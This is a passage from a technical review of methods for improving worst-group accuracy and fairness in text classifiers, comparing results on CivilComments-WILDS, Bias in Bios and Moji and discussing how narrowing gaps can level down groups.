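Most of the evidence comes from CivilComments-WILDS, a dataset in *WILDS*. It contains 448,000 comments on online articles, labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Each identity has a toxic and a non-toxic group, which makes 16 overlapping groups, and the score is the lowest accuracy in any group. A low score can mean that the classifier misses abuse aimed at people with one of these identities or flags harmless comments about them.

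*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists how many comments of each kind the data contain. About 60% of the 269,038 training comments mention no identity. These comments affect training and the average accuracy but belong to none of the 16 cells. Only 11% of comments are toxic, so a classifier that labeled every comment non-toxic would be right on 88.6% of the test set but have 0% accuracy in its worst cell.

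*WILDS* concluded in 2020 that existing training methods still left large drops in performance across its datasets. Later experiments on the comments gave more favourable results.

### How much the worst cell improves

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) compares several methods for fine-tuning BERT on these comments, with five runs of each. Class reweighting gives toxic and harmless comments equal total weight and uses no identity labels in training. The method the paper is named after uses a second, smaller model to choose the weights. This model's capacity is limited so that it can raise the weight of comments that share a simple trait, but not of scattered mislabeled comments.

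| Method | Average accuracy | Worst of 16 cells | Worst of 72 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) | 92.3% | 57.2% | 52.8% |
| Class reweighting | 91.7% | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 90.8% | 69.4% | 60.5% |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO | 90.5% | 68.7% | 62.9% |
| Group DRO | 88.5% | 70.0% | 63.0% |

Group DRO, which trains on the highest group loss, gains 12.8 points in the worst group. Class reweighting gains 10.5 points without using labels for whom each comment mentions. This suggests that the worst group under ordinary fine-tuning consists of toxic comments. A model trained mostly on harmless comments tends to classify comments as harmless, so it misses toxic ones.

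The methods differ more in their effect on average accuracy. Group DRO lowers it by 3.8 points, which is about 5,100 additional errors on the 133,782 test comments, while class reweighting lowers it by 0.6 points, or about 800 errors. Group DRO's average is about the same as that of the program that labels every comment harmless, although Group DRO catches most of the abuse in every cell. Group DRO is slightly better for someone who cares only about the worst cell, but anyone who gives some weight to the other comments has good reason to prefer class reweighting.

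Two other methods that look for hard examples without group labels, Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO, helped less, reaching only 58.9% and 60.2% in the worst cell. CVaR DRO trains on whichever examples have the highest losses, with no limit on how it selects them, so it can concentrate on mislabelled comments.

The last column of the table shows whether the gains depend on the choice of cells. It adds cells that combine two identities with a label, such as harmless comments that mention both women and Black people. Eight identities form 28 pairs, which with two labels gives 56 new cells in addition to the original 16. Scores fall for every method. Some of the drop is inevitable, because adding cells can't raise the minimum and small cells have noisy scores. But most of the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning remains. It falls from 12.8 to 10.2 points for Group DRO and from 10.5 to 9.1 for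 class reweighting.

Just Train Twice's advantage shrinks the most, from 12.2 points to 7.7. It is 1.7 points ahead of class reweighting on 16 cells and 1.4 points behind on 72. Neither difference is much larger than the noise between runs, so it is unclear from these results which method is better.

### Simple balancing against complex methods

The broadest comparison is by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*. They tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models, and released the benchmark as SubpopBench. Their main finding is that the algorithms help with some problems in the data and not with others. They distinguish four:

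- spurious correlation, where an attribute predicts the label in training but not in the test;
- attribute imbalance, where some groups are rare;
- class imbalance, where some labels are rare;
- attribute generalisation, where some groups are missing from training altogether.

They classify the comments as a case of attribute and class imbalance. Balancing should do well on such data because it corrects the imbalance.

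*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reprints some of these results next to those of its own method, SCER. ReSample is a form of balanced sampling, and LISA trains the model on blends of examples from different groups.

| Method | Comments: average | Comments: worst cell | Sentence pairs: average | Sentence pairs: worst cell |
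|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) | 85.4% | 63.7% | 80.9% | 66.8% |
| Group DRO | 81.8% | 70.6% | 81.1% | 76.0% |
| ReSample | 82.2% | 73.3% | 77.2% | 72.3% |
| LISA | 82.7% | 73.7% | 80.3% | 73.3% |
| SCER | 81.7% | 74.0% | 80.4% | 76.8% |

On comments, ReSample beats Group DRO and comes within 0.7 points of SCER, which has the best score in the table. The standard deviation of SCER's score is 1.0, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two is better. On sentence pairs, where words like "never" are a misleading shortcut, ReSample is 4.5 points behind SCER and loses more average accuracy. The success of simple balancing on these comments therefore doesn't carry over to every task.

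SCER combines a Group DRO-style loss with a penalty on the representation. For each combination of label and identity, training computes the average representation of its examples. The differences between identities with the same label give a "spurious" direction $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, and the differences between labels within the same identity give a "core" direction $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. With $\beta$ for the weights of the last layer, the loss is

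$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst group}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\,\text{cor}(\beta, \Delta_{\text{spur}})\,\lVert\Delta_{\text{spur}}\rVert - \lambda_{\text{core}}\,\text{cor}(\beta, \Delta_{\text{core}})\,\lVert\Delta_{\text{core}}\rVert$$

The correlations measure how closely the last layer's weights line up with each direction. The loss rises if the classifier relies on what distinguishes comments about Muslims from comments about Christians, and falls if it relies on what distinguishes toxic from harmless comments about the same group. Unlike adversarial removal, SCER doesn't try to make the groups indistinguishable. On comments, it beats Group DRO by 3.4 points in the worst cell, with almost the same average. The penalty therefore seems to improve on Group DRO, but SCER does not do much better than resampling.

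Yang and colleagues also warn that raising worst-group accuracy can lower other measures, such as the worst precision. Suppose that 160 of 1,000 comments about some group are toxic. One classifier catches 60% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A second catches 75% and wrongly flags 15%. The lower of the two accuracies, on toxic and on harmless comments, rises from 60% to 75%, but the share of flagged comments that are toxic falls from 70% to 49%. The second classifier could well be worse for a platform that removes flagged comments automatically. If human moderators review the flags, catching more toxic comments may justify the extra work.

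### Why the baselines disagree

Ordinary fine-tuning of BERT scores 57.2% in the worst cell in one of these tables and 63.7% in the other. The table with the lower worst-cell score has the higher average accuracy, at 92.3% compared with 85.4%. Differences between training runs are too small to explain the gap in worst-cell scores, since both studies report an uncertainty of about one point for them.

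The most likely reason is the data. SubpopBench has 148,304 training examples from CivilComments, compared with about 269,000 in the standard version. Its largest cell has only 31,282 examples, so it seems to leave out the comments that mention no identity, most of which are harmless and would form a far larger cell. Comments that mention an identity are toxic about twice as often as the rest (16% against 8% in the standard training data) and are probably harder to classify, which would explain the lower average. Leaving out the other comments also raises the share of toxic examples in the training data, which may be why the baseline's worst cell starts higher.

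The size of a method's gain depends on the baseline. Group DRO reaches about 70% in both studies, but this is a gain of 12.8 points in the first and 6.9 in the second. SCER gains 10.3 points over the baseline in its own table, but comparing its 74.0% with the first study's 57.2% baseline would suggest a gain of nearly 17 points.

### Finding the groups automatically

Labelling the identities in hundreds of thousands of comments is expensive. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, replace these labels with patterns that a language model proposes. For comments, the procedure is as follows:

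1. A language model reads batches of unlabelled comments, from a sample of 5,000, and proposes surface patterns that might mislead a classifier. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any comment.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label, and a separate part of the data has to confirm each association.
3. GPT-4o edits comments to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops enough on average, the classifier was relying on the pattern.
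4. Each remaining pattern divides the comments into four groups, by whether the pattern is present and whether the comment is toxic. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) then retrains the last layer on balanced samples of these groups.

Ten patterns passed the statistical tests on CivilComments. Six contain identity words and together cover all eight identities except male and female. Others pick out derogatory language, interjections and frequent use of "you".

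Ravuru and Srivastava also tried simpler ways of finding patterns, using BERT and retraining the last layer in the same way each time. Scores are averages over three runs.

| Source of the groups | Average accuracy | Worst of 16 cells |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 92.6% | 59.0% |
| Ten words most associated with a label | 90.4% | 64.8% |
| Associated words that pass the statistical tests | 90.5% | 68.2% |
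| Language model's proposals without tests | 89.7% | 65.1% |
| Full procedure | 91.0% | 71.8% |

The full procedure raises accuracy in the worst cell by 12.9 points, to 71.8%, but lowers average accuracy by 1.6 points. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, though in a separate experiment. The 71.8% was obtained without one of the ten patterns, which failed a stricter version of the editing test for BERT. With all ten, the score is 70.7%. The two kinds of groups therefore work about equally well. With RoBERTa, accuracy in the worst cell was 55.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 72.1% with DFR, so the gain isn't specific to BERT.

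The ten words in the second row are all insults, so groups based on them contain no information about identities. Even so, the average score is almost 6 points above ordinary fine-tuning. This is weak evidence on its own because the runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. But it fits with the success of class reweighting, since every version of the retraining balances toxic and harmless comments.

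Several other methods also beat ordinary fine-tuning when they used the automatically found patterns. LEACE, which removes the patterns' directions from the representation much as INLP does for group membership, reached 65.4% with BERT. SCER reached 67.1%, well below the 74.0% that Park and colleagues report. The rerun used the larger standard dataset and gave SCER a single attribute (whether any of the patterns was present) instead of the eight identities, so the lower score isn't a failed replication.

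Product of experts trains the main classifier alongside a simple model that sees only the patterns, so that the main classifier learns mostly from what the patterns don't explain. It scored 66.0% in the worst cell when the full procedure defined its groups, and 69.3% when the list of insults did. The full procedure did better on all eight harmless cells and worse on all eight toxic ones, but the worst-cell score doesn't reflect the gains on harmless comments. With the full procedure, people who want to discuss their religion or sexuality would have fewer comments wrongly flagged, but the classifier would miss more abuse aimed at the same groups.

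### A score of 80% that isn't comparable

Ye and colleagues report that their method, Evidential Alignment, reaches 80.2% worst-group accuracy and 87.1% average accuracy without using identity labels. Ordinary fine-tuning reaches 57.4% worst-group accuracy in their table, so the method appears to gain almost 23 points.

It probably doesn't. Their description of the data divides the comments into four cells, by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. If the score is the lowest of these four, a high score is easier to reach than on the lowest of 16, because the four cells pool comments about different identities. The table also gives 81.8% for DFR, far above the 70.1% that Ravuru and Srivastava quote for it on 16 cells, while the baseline matches other studies' 16-cell scores. The table most likely mixes four-cell and 16-cell scores. If so, the fairest comparison is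 with DFR, which does slightly better but uses group labels from the validation set.

Evidential Alignment has two stages, both of which train only the last layer. In the first, the classifier produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ labels, from which it computes an uncertainty:

$$u(x) = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(e_k(x) + 1\right)}$$

The second stage retrains the last layer on held-out comments, drawing toxic and harmless ones equally often. Examples that the first stage classified correctly have a weight of 1, and those it got wrong have a weight of $u(x)$. Evidence can't be negative, so $u(x)$ can't exceed 1, and the formula never gives a mistake more weight than a correct answer, although Ye and colleagues describe it as giving more weight to uncertain mistakes. It gives little weight to confident mistakes. For example, a comment with evidence of 7.5 for the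 wrong label and 0.5 for the right one has a weight of 0.2. Reducing the weight of mistakes could protect against wrong labels in the data, but it is the opposite of what Just Train Twice does. Here too, balanced sampling of the labels may account for much of the improvement.

### Race, gender and religion in a hate-speech study

The experiments so far measure the worst cell. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) instead measure gaps between groups, and their results are much less encouraging. They fine-tuned BERT on comments from the Civil Comments collection that contain words for a race (Black or White), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They excluded comments that refer to a group by a slur, because a slur is reasonable evidence of toxicity. Each test set contains the same number of comments about each group.

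They tried six debiasing methods. Two of them balance the training data, either by group or by group and label. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of comments with the identity words swapped. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Attention entropy encourages the model to spread its attention over more of the text. Causal debias, which is related to IRM, looks for features whose relation to the label is stable.

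Their measure of disparity adds up each group's distance from the average of the groups:

$$\text{Disp} = \sum_{g} \left| M_g - \bar{M} \right|$$

For two groups, this is the difference between them. For the three religions, it can be larger than the difference between the best and the worst, so the religion columns aren't comparable with the others. The table gives disparities, in percentage points, in the false positive rate (FPR) and in the false negative rate (FNR), the share of toxic comments missed.

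| Method | Race: FPR | Race: FNR | Gender: FPR | Gender: FNR | Religion: FPR | Religion: FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 5.8 | 30.9 |
| Group balance | 0.3 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 11.5 | 30.3 |
| Group and label balance | 2.4 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 33.1 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 5.9 | 18.5 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 24.1 |
| Dropout | 0.8 | 10.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 27.2 |
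| Attention entropy | 1.0 | 11.7 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 26.5 |
| Causal debias | 3.9 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 30.5 |

The largest disparities are in missed abuse. Ordinary fine-tuning misses toxic comments about one racial group 10 points more often than those about the other, and five of the six methods widen this gap. Counterfactual augmentation nearly doubles it, yet this method does best on individual unfairness, which is how much a prediction changes when the identity words are swapped. It reduces that from 3.2 to 0.5 points. Training on copies of comments with these words swapped evidently teaches the model to ignore them, but comments about different groups also differ in other ways, and the errors from those differences remain.

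For gender, all six methods reduce the disparity in missed abuse but increase the disparity in false flags, which was close to zero to begin with. For religion, balancing the groups doubles the disparity in false flags. Across missed abuse, false flags and accuracy, the methods widen 25 of the 54 disparities, including 14 of the 18 for race.

Wang and colleagues don't report worst-group scores, but for race and gender one can work them out. With two groups of equal size, the lower accuracy is the overall accuracy minus half the difference:

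| Method | Race: accuracy gap | Race: worse group's accuracy | Gender: accuracy gap | Gender: worse group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.1 | 77.4% | 3.3 | 86.4% |
| Group balance | 3.1 | 77.7% | 2.8 | 85.9% |
| Group and label balance | 1.8 | 77.1% | 2.8 | 85.7% |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 2.4 | 75.7% | 3.6 | 84.9% |
| Dropout | 2.3 | 77.4% | 2.1 | 87.2% |
| Attention entropy | 2.6 | 77.9% | 2.1 | 86.7% |
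| Causal debias | 0.0 | 78.8% | 2.7 | 84.9% |

The gap between groups narrowed in 7 of the 12 comparisons, but in 4 of those 7 the worse-served group's accuracy fell. Most of the changes are small. The test set for race has 2,000 comments per group, which gives a sampling error of about one point. Only counterfactual augmentation and causal debias changed the worse-served group's accuracy by more than that. Causal debias raised it by 1.5 points for race but lowered it by 1.6 for gender.

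These results are consistent with the gains on CivilComments-WILDS. The accuracies here are for whole groups, and they can be high even when accuracy is low on toxic comments, where balancing seems to help most. The worst of the 16 cells in CivilComments-WILDS also starts at a much lower accuracy, so it has more room to improve.

Wang and colleagues also had Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model, classify the comments using a definition of hate speech and no further training. Its accuracy was 79.8% for both comments about women and comments about men, while BERT's was 86.4% even for the gender it classified less accurately. As with the linear classifier on court cases, the less accurate model had the smaller gap. Instructing Qwen to be fair reduced its disparity in false flags across religions from 21.1 to 4.7 points but increased its accuracy disparity from 17.4 to 19.3 points.

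Wang and colleagues had more success when they penalised the model during training for relying on identity words, as Jin and colleagues did with explanation regularisation. Across several ways of measuring that reliance, the penalty consistently reduced the disparity in missed abuse for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. However, Wang and colleagues used validation data to choose the strength of the penalty separately for each fairness measure, so the best results on different measures can come from different models. A developer who deploys a single model may not get all of the improvements.

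## Do the methods help in predicting occupation and tweet sentiment?

On tweets, all eight methods in the broadest comparison raised overall accuracy, cut the gap between dialects by more than half, and improved results for the worse-served tweets. On biographies, the methods mostly narrow the gap between women and men, often with some loss of accuracy. The few published scores for the worse-served gender changed by about two points or less with every method but one.

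### Two datasets with different imbalances

Bias in Bios contains 397,340 short English biographies from a public crawl of the web. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most common occupations. The classifier predicts the occupation from the biography with this first sentence removed.

The data are uneven in both occupation and gender. Professors account for 30% of the training biographies and rappers for 0.4%. Women make up 93% of dietitians, 91% of nurses and 15% of surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried deleting first names and pronouns. With three older types of classifier, this narrowed the gaps between women's and men's true positive rates and left accuracy about the same. But the correlation between an occupation's share of women and women's advantage in true positive rate fell only from 0.82–0.86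 to 0.71–0.74.

Moji consists of tweets that Blodgett and colleagues collected. The task is to classify each tweet as happy or sad, and the correct label comes from an emoji that the dataset leaves out of the text. The two groups are tweets that resemble African American English and tweets that resemble Standard American English. *fairlib* (2022), which describes a software library for such experiments, makes clear that this attribute depends on language use, although papers often call it race.

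The imbalance in Moji is artificial, unlike the one in Bias in Bios. Of the 100,000 training tweets, 40% are happy and in African American English, 40% are sad and in Standard American English, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. A classifier could therefore label 80% of the training tweets correctly from dialect alone. The 8,000 test tweets are split evenly among the four combinations, so a classifier that used only dialect would label just 50% of them correctly.

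### Eight methods on tweets

Han and colleagues systematically compared ordinary training with eight methods described earlier. The gap is again the root mean square of the differences in true positive rate. The table gives their results on Moji, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap | Average for the worse-served dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.5% | 39.2 | 53–59% |
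| Downsampling | 75.9% | 13.1 | 69–71% |
| Reweighting | 76.0% | 13.8 | 69–71% |
| INLP | 73.2% | 18.0 | 64–67% |
| Adversarial removal | 75.1% | 9.6 | 70–72% |
| Diverse adversaries | 75.7% | 10.1 | 71–72% |
| FairBatch | 75.0% | 9.5 | 70–72% |
| Class-wise equal-opportunity penalty | 75.1% | 9.3 | 70–72% |
| Global equal-opportunity penalty | 75.6% | 10.2 | 71–72% |

Han and colleagues don't report the last column, but it follows from the other two because the test cells are equally large. For each label, take the true positive rate of the dialect that the classifier serves worse, and call the average of these two rates $L$. Then

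$$\text{accuracy} - \frac{\text{gap}}{2} \;\le\; L \;\le\; \text{accuracy} - \frac{\text{gap}}{2\sqrt{2}}$$

$L$ is at the lower end if the dialects differ equally on happy and sad tweets, and at the upper end if they differ on only one of the two.

Every method therefore helped the worse-served tweets on average, by at least 5 points for INLP and at least 10 for the other methods. The better-served tweets fell from 86–92% to roughly 78–83%, but they lost less than the worse-served tweets gained. We can't tell from this calculation which of the four combinations of dialect and sentiment did worst, because one sentiment may be harder to recognise than the other in both dialects.

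### From stereotyped to anti-stereotyped training data

Han and colleagues then changed the training data while keeping the test set fixed. If $P$ is the original distribution of labels and groups and $Q$ a balanced one, they trained on

$$P' = (1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q$$

The data keep their original stereotypes at $\alpha = 0$, are balanced at $\alpha = 1$, and have reversed stereotypes at $\alpha = 2$. For example, if 90% of nurses in the original data are women, the share is 50% at $\alpha = 1$ and 10% at $\alpha = 2$. Where the formula gave a negative share, it was set to zero and the other shares were rescaled.

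On Moji, when happy and sad tweets were equally common, most methods did about equally well regardless of the link between dialect and sentiment. The exceptions were ordinary training and INLP. When one sentiment was rare, reweighting and the global equal-opportunity penalty clearly had the best accuracy and the best combination of accuracy and gap.

Reweighting and the global penalty correct both imbalances, between dialects and between sentiments. In one version of the data, 72% of tweets are happy and in Standard American English, 18% are happy and in African American English, 2% are sad and in Standard American English, and 8% are sad and in African American English. Downsampling within each label balances the dialects by reducing the happy tweets to 18% of the original data in each dialect and the sad tweets to 2% in each. But 90% of the remaining tweets are still happy, so the classifier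 learns to favour the happy label. Reweighting gives each of the four combinations of dialect and sentiment a quarter of the total weight, which matches the test set. The global penalty has a similar effect because it also penalises differences between labels. Part of the two methods' success therefore comes from the test set's even split. If 90% of the tweets on a platform really were happy, training for an even split could lower overall accuracy.

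An ordinary classifier was less fair when exactly half of the happy tweets were in African American English than when 40% were, so some of the gap between dialects must come from something other than the numbers of examples.

### Why the ranking changed on biographies

The biography test set keeps its natural proportions, so 30% of its biographies are of professors. Training on equal numbers from all 56 combinations of occupation and gender therefore gives the classifier different proportions from those in the test set. When Han and colleagues moved the training data from natural to jointly balanced proportions, the gaps shrank but overall accuracy didn't improve. Past balance, accuracy fell sharply and the ordinary classifier's gap widened again.

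The best method depended on the type of imbalance. When both occupations and genders were unbalanced, the global equal-opportunity penalty again did best. When only the share of women within each occupation varied, it did worse than the class-wise version, which doesn't also try to equalise the occupations. The two adversarial methods did best in that case because they pool all the labels and aren't affected by the number of occupations.

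Some methods also had trouble with rare cells. Only 183 of the 2,567 dietitians in the training data are men, so downsampling that balances men and women within every occupation and preserves the occupations' proportions can keep no more than about 14% of the biographies. Downsampling had the lowest accuracy. FairBatch stopped with an error in the most strongly reversed versions because some batches contained no example of a cell that it needed. Han and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every setting, and that tests on the standard version of a dataset can't support general claims about which method works.

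Their comparison has two limits as evidence about worst-group performance in fine-tuned models. The first is that the encoders were frozen. The encoder was BERT for biographies and DeepMoji, an older model pretrained on 1.2 billion tweets, for tweets. Training changed only a small network on top, with two layers of 300 units. An adversary could change how this network used the encoder's output, but not the output itself, and full fine-tuning might produce a different ranking of the methods. Results with a frozen encoder can also depend on details unrelated to fairness. In their earlier paper on balanced training, Han and colleagues averaged BERT's vectors for all the word pieces in each biography instead of using the vector for the special marker. This change alone raised accuracy by 1.4 points and improved the gap measure by 2.4.

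The second limit is that the main fairness score was a gap. The calculation for Moji doesn't work for biographies because the cells differ greatly in size, so we can't tell whether the worse-served gender gained. The gap also gives every occupation the same weight. The test set contains only about 34 women rappers, so one more error among them lowers their true positive rate by 3 points.

### Newer results on biographies

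Two papers from 2025 report accuracy and the same kind of gap for several methods on BERT representations. SUP is another projection method, and Gate is a classifier that also receives the group label as input.

| Source | Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leteno and colleagues | Ordinary training | 82.3% | 14.9 |
| | INLP | 82.3% | 11.4 |
| | Adversarial removal | 81.9% | 9.4 |
| | FairBatch | 82.2% | 10.5 |
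| | Global equal-opportunity penalty | 81.7% | 11.6 |
| | Gate with balanced training | 83.7% | 9.6 |
| | Wasserstein penalty | 82.4% | 11.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Ordinary training | 81.1% | 16.3 |
| | INLP | 74.3% | 7.9 |
| | Several adversaries | 60.2% | 6.1 |
| | SUP | 79.3% | 15.7 |
| | FSRL | 80.4% | 12.7 |

Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, propose the Wasserstein penalty. They train one small network to predict gender and another to predict occupation, and penalise statistical dependence between the two networks' internal representations, $Z_g$ and $Z_y$:

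$$\ell + \beta\, W_1\big(p(Z_y, Z_g),\; p(Z_y)\,p(Z_g)\big)$$

The Wasserstein distance, $W_1$, measures how far apart two distributions are. Here it is zero when the two representations are independent. The method narrows the gap by about 4 points with no loss of accuracy, though adversarial removal and Gate narrow it more.

Its main advantage is that it doesn't require gender labels for the biographies. The gap was 11.1 whether Leteno and colleagues trained the gender network on 8,640 artificial sentences or on 2,700 generated descriptions of people. The network's training text still has to resemble the biographies. When they deleted gendered words from the descriptions, the gap rose to 13.2, and an extra step that aligned the descriptions with the biographies brought it back to 11.3.

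In their results, hiding gender more thoroughly did not equalise errors in occupation prediction. With the standard penalty, another classifier could still recover gender from the occupation network about 97% of the time. A penalty 100 times as strong reduced this to 78%, but the gap grew from 11.0 to 12.1 and accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.2%. On tweets with a weak penalty, the rule for selecting the final model picked one that was right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing, because its gap was only 0.5.

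Leteno and colleagues took most of their other figures from earlier papers. They describe several of the models behind those figures as using a fine-tuned BERT, but this is doubtful. On Moji, the results described this way nearly match those that Han and colleagues obtained with a frozen DeepMoji encoder, and Leteno and colleagues say that they had no access to the original tweets. The figures therefore aren't reliable evidence about full fine-tuning.

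Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, certainly used a frozen BERT. Their method, FSRL, trains a new representation $R$ that should contain as much as possible about the occupation $Y$ and as little as possible about the gender $G$:

$$-\alpha\, V(R, Y) + (1-\alpha)\, V(R, G) + \lambda\, D(R)$$

$V$ is distance covariance, a measure of dependence that is zero only when two variables are independent, and $D$ keeps the representation close to a normal distribution. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the gap fell by 3.6 points and accuracy by 0.7. The remaining gaps were almost uncorrelated with the share of women in each occupation, so they no longer followed the stereotype. Although Zhou and colleagues removed gendered words from the biographies before training, ordinary training still left a gap of 16.3 points.

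The adversaries in their comparison have the smallest gap in the table, but they lowered accuracy by 21 points, so it is hard to see how women or men could have benefited from the resulting classifier. INLP's effect on accuracy depends heavily on the implementation. It lowered accuracy by 7 points in this comparison but not at all in the figures that Leteno and colleagues collected.

A third comparison, in *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), uses demographic parity, a measure that doesn't suit the task. The method adds small trainable modules to a frozen BERT, some for occupation and some for gender, and adds random noise to the output of the gender modules. The paper reports 80.6% accuracy and a demographic parity gap of 1.6, compared with 72.8% and 2.0 for ordinary training. This baseline is 8 to 10 points less accurate than those in the other papers, so the gain in accuracy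 may come more from a weak baseline than from the method.

Women and men in the data often have different jobs, so even a perfect classifier would have a demographic parity gap. Based on the training counts, that gap would average about 1.6 points over the 28 occupations. If Tang and colleagues averaged the same way, as the size of their figures suggests, their method does as well as a perfect classifier on this measure but misclassifies almost a fifth of the biographies.

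### Scores for the worse-served gender

Few papers report separate scores for each gender. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) does, but for Llama, a family of generative models. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) reports BERT's macro-F1 for the gender with the lower score. It compares projection methods that remove gender information from the representations of an already trained encoder. RLACE, LEACE and SUP remove linear directions, as INLP does, while KCE and the paper's own method, also called KINDER, target nonlinear patterns as well.

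They ran the comparison on biographies twice, and the second time they averaged over three training runs.

| Method | First comparison: accuracy | Gap | Worse gender's macro-F1 | Second comparison: accuracy | Gap | Worse gender's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without erasure | 80.9% | 16.2 | 70.7 | 80.1% | 19.6 | 66.4 |
| INLP | 80.7% | 14.9 | 70.3 | 79.0% | 14.7 | 66.9 |
| RLACE | 79.8% | 14.8 | 69.1 | 79.8% | 16.2 | 67.7 |
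| LEACE | 80.7% | 14.5 | 70.5 | 79.4% | 13.0 | 67.1 |
| KCE | 79.8% | 16.5 | 68.6 | 78.2% | 16.3 | 66.6 |
| SUP | 80.8% | 15.9 | 71.0 | 79.5% | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| KINDER | 81.9% | 15.2 | 73.9 | 82.1% | 14.3 | 71.7 |

Of the five older methods, INLP, RLACE, LEACE and KCE lowered the worse-served gender's score in the first comparison and raised it in the second, while SUP did the opposite. The baseline differs by 4.3 points between the two comparisons, more than twice the largest effect of any of these methods. Their effect on the gap is more consistent, since four of the five narrowed it both times.

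KINDER is the only method that helped the worse-served gender in both comparisons, raising its macro-F1 by 3.2 and 5.2 points. It first converts the representation into a larger set of nonlinear features, then finds the average for each gender and removes the directions in which these averages differ. The conversion could explain part of the gain, because the added features may help the classifier regardless of gender. Macro-F1 for all biographies together rose by 2.9 points in the first comparison, almost as much as for the worse-served gender, but by only 1.7 points in the second, much less than for the worse-served gender. Running the classifier on the nonlinear features without removing any directions would show how much the removal contributes.

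On Moji, Mogharabin and colleagues found that KINDER raised macro-F1 for the worse-served dialect from 62.1 to 65.3, while all five older methods lowered it by 0.3 to 1.1 points. Han and colleagues had found a clear benefit from INLP on tweets. The test data may explain the difference. Mogharabin and colleagues seem to have kept the link between dialect and sentiment in their evaluation, with only 5% of tweets in the smallest dialect-sentiment group. Dialect would then still help predict sentiment in the test, so a classifier that can no longer use it would make more mistakes.

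## When the gap shrinks, is the worst-served group better off?

The worst-served group is often no better off when the gap shrinks. On court cases, mitigation algorithms narrowed the gap relative to ordinary fine-tuning in 27 comparisons, and in 13 of those the worst group's score fell. *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (Zhu, Stureborg and Fain, 2023), which predicted occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies, reports the gap narrowing when both groups gained, when one gained and the other lost, and when neither gained. The table gives true positive rates before and after mitigation.

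| Occupation and method | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoga teachers, INLP | 43.4% → 57.2% | 67.6% → 69.9% | 24.2 → 12.7 |
| Surgeons, INLP | 62.4% → 58.3% | 36.1% → 42.6% | 26.2 → 15.6 |
| Teachers, equal-opportunity adjustment | 45.4% → 34.5% | 59.0% → 36.7% | 13.6 → 2.1 |

The gap almost disappears for teachers, but the classifier now misses nearly two thirds of both the men and the women.

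### The levelling-down argument

Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the problem using a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer risk and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. A developer can move the least certain "low risk" Black patients to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Suppose the developer does this until any more false alarms would be unacceptable, and a gap in recall remains. Moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk" would close it. Black patients gain nothing from this second step, and the system misses more cancers in white patients. But either step improves a measure of the gap in recall.

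Parity requires two numbers to be equal without saying how high they should be. In practice, developers settle the level by choosing the most accurate model among those that are equal enough, and this usually means moving both groups. Near the most accurate cut-off, the number of extra errors grows roughly with the square of the change in recall. If the worse-served group's recall rises by $u$ points and the better-served group's falls by $d$, the cost for two similar groups of equal size is about

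$$a\,(u^2 + d^2) \quad \text{with} \quad u + d = \text{gap}$$

where $a$ is a constant. Closing a 10-point gap entirely by raising the lower group costs $100a$, while moving each group by 5 points costs $50a$. The cheaper solution takes 5 points from the better-served group.

In that example the worse-served group still gains 5 points. Mittelstadt and colleagues nevertheless call the other group's loss levelling down, because that loss does nothing for the worse-served group. They found the same pattern when they ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits on tables of personal data: the disadvantaged group's rates rose and the advantaged group's fell. This is less serious than strict levelling down, in which the worst-served group gains nothing. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that the strict kind can occur when a model can't tell the groups apart, or when developers measure errors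 on training data that the model has already fitted perfectly. They cite work on images by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods lowered average recall for every group.

Their proposed alternative is a minimum rate constraint. The developer maximises accuracy subject to a floor $k$ under every group's recall:

$$\max_\theta \; \text{accuracy}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_g \text{TPR}_g(\theta) \ge k$$

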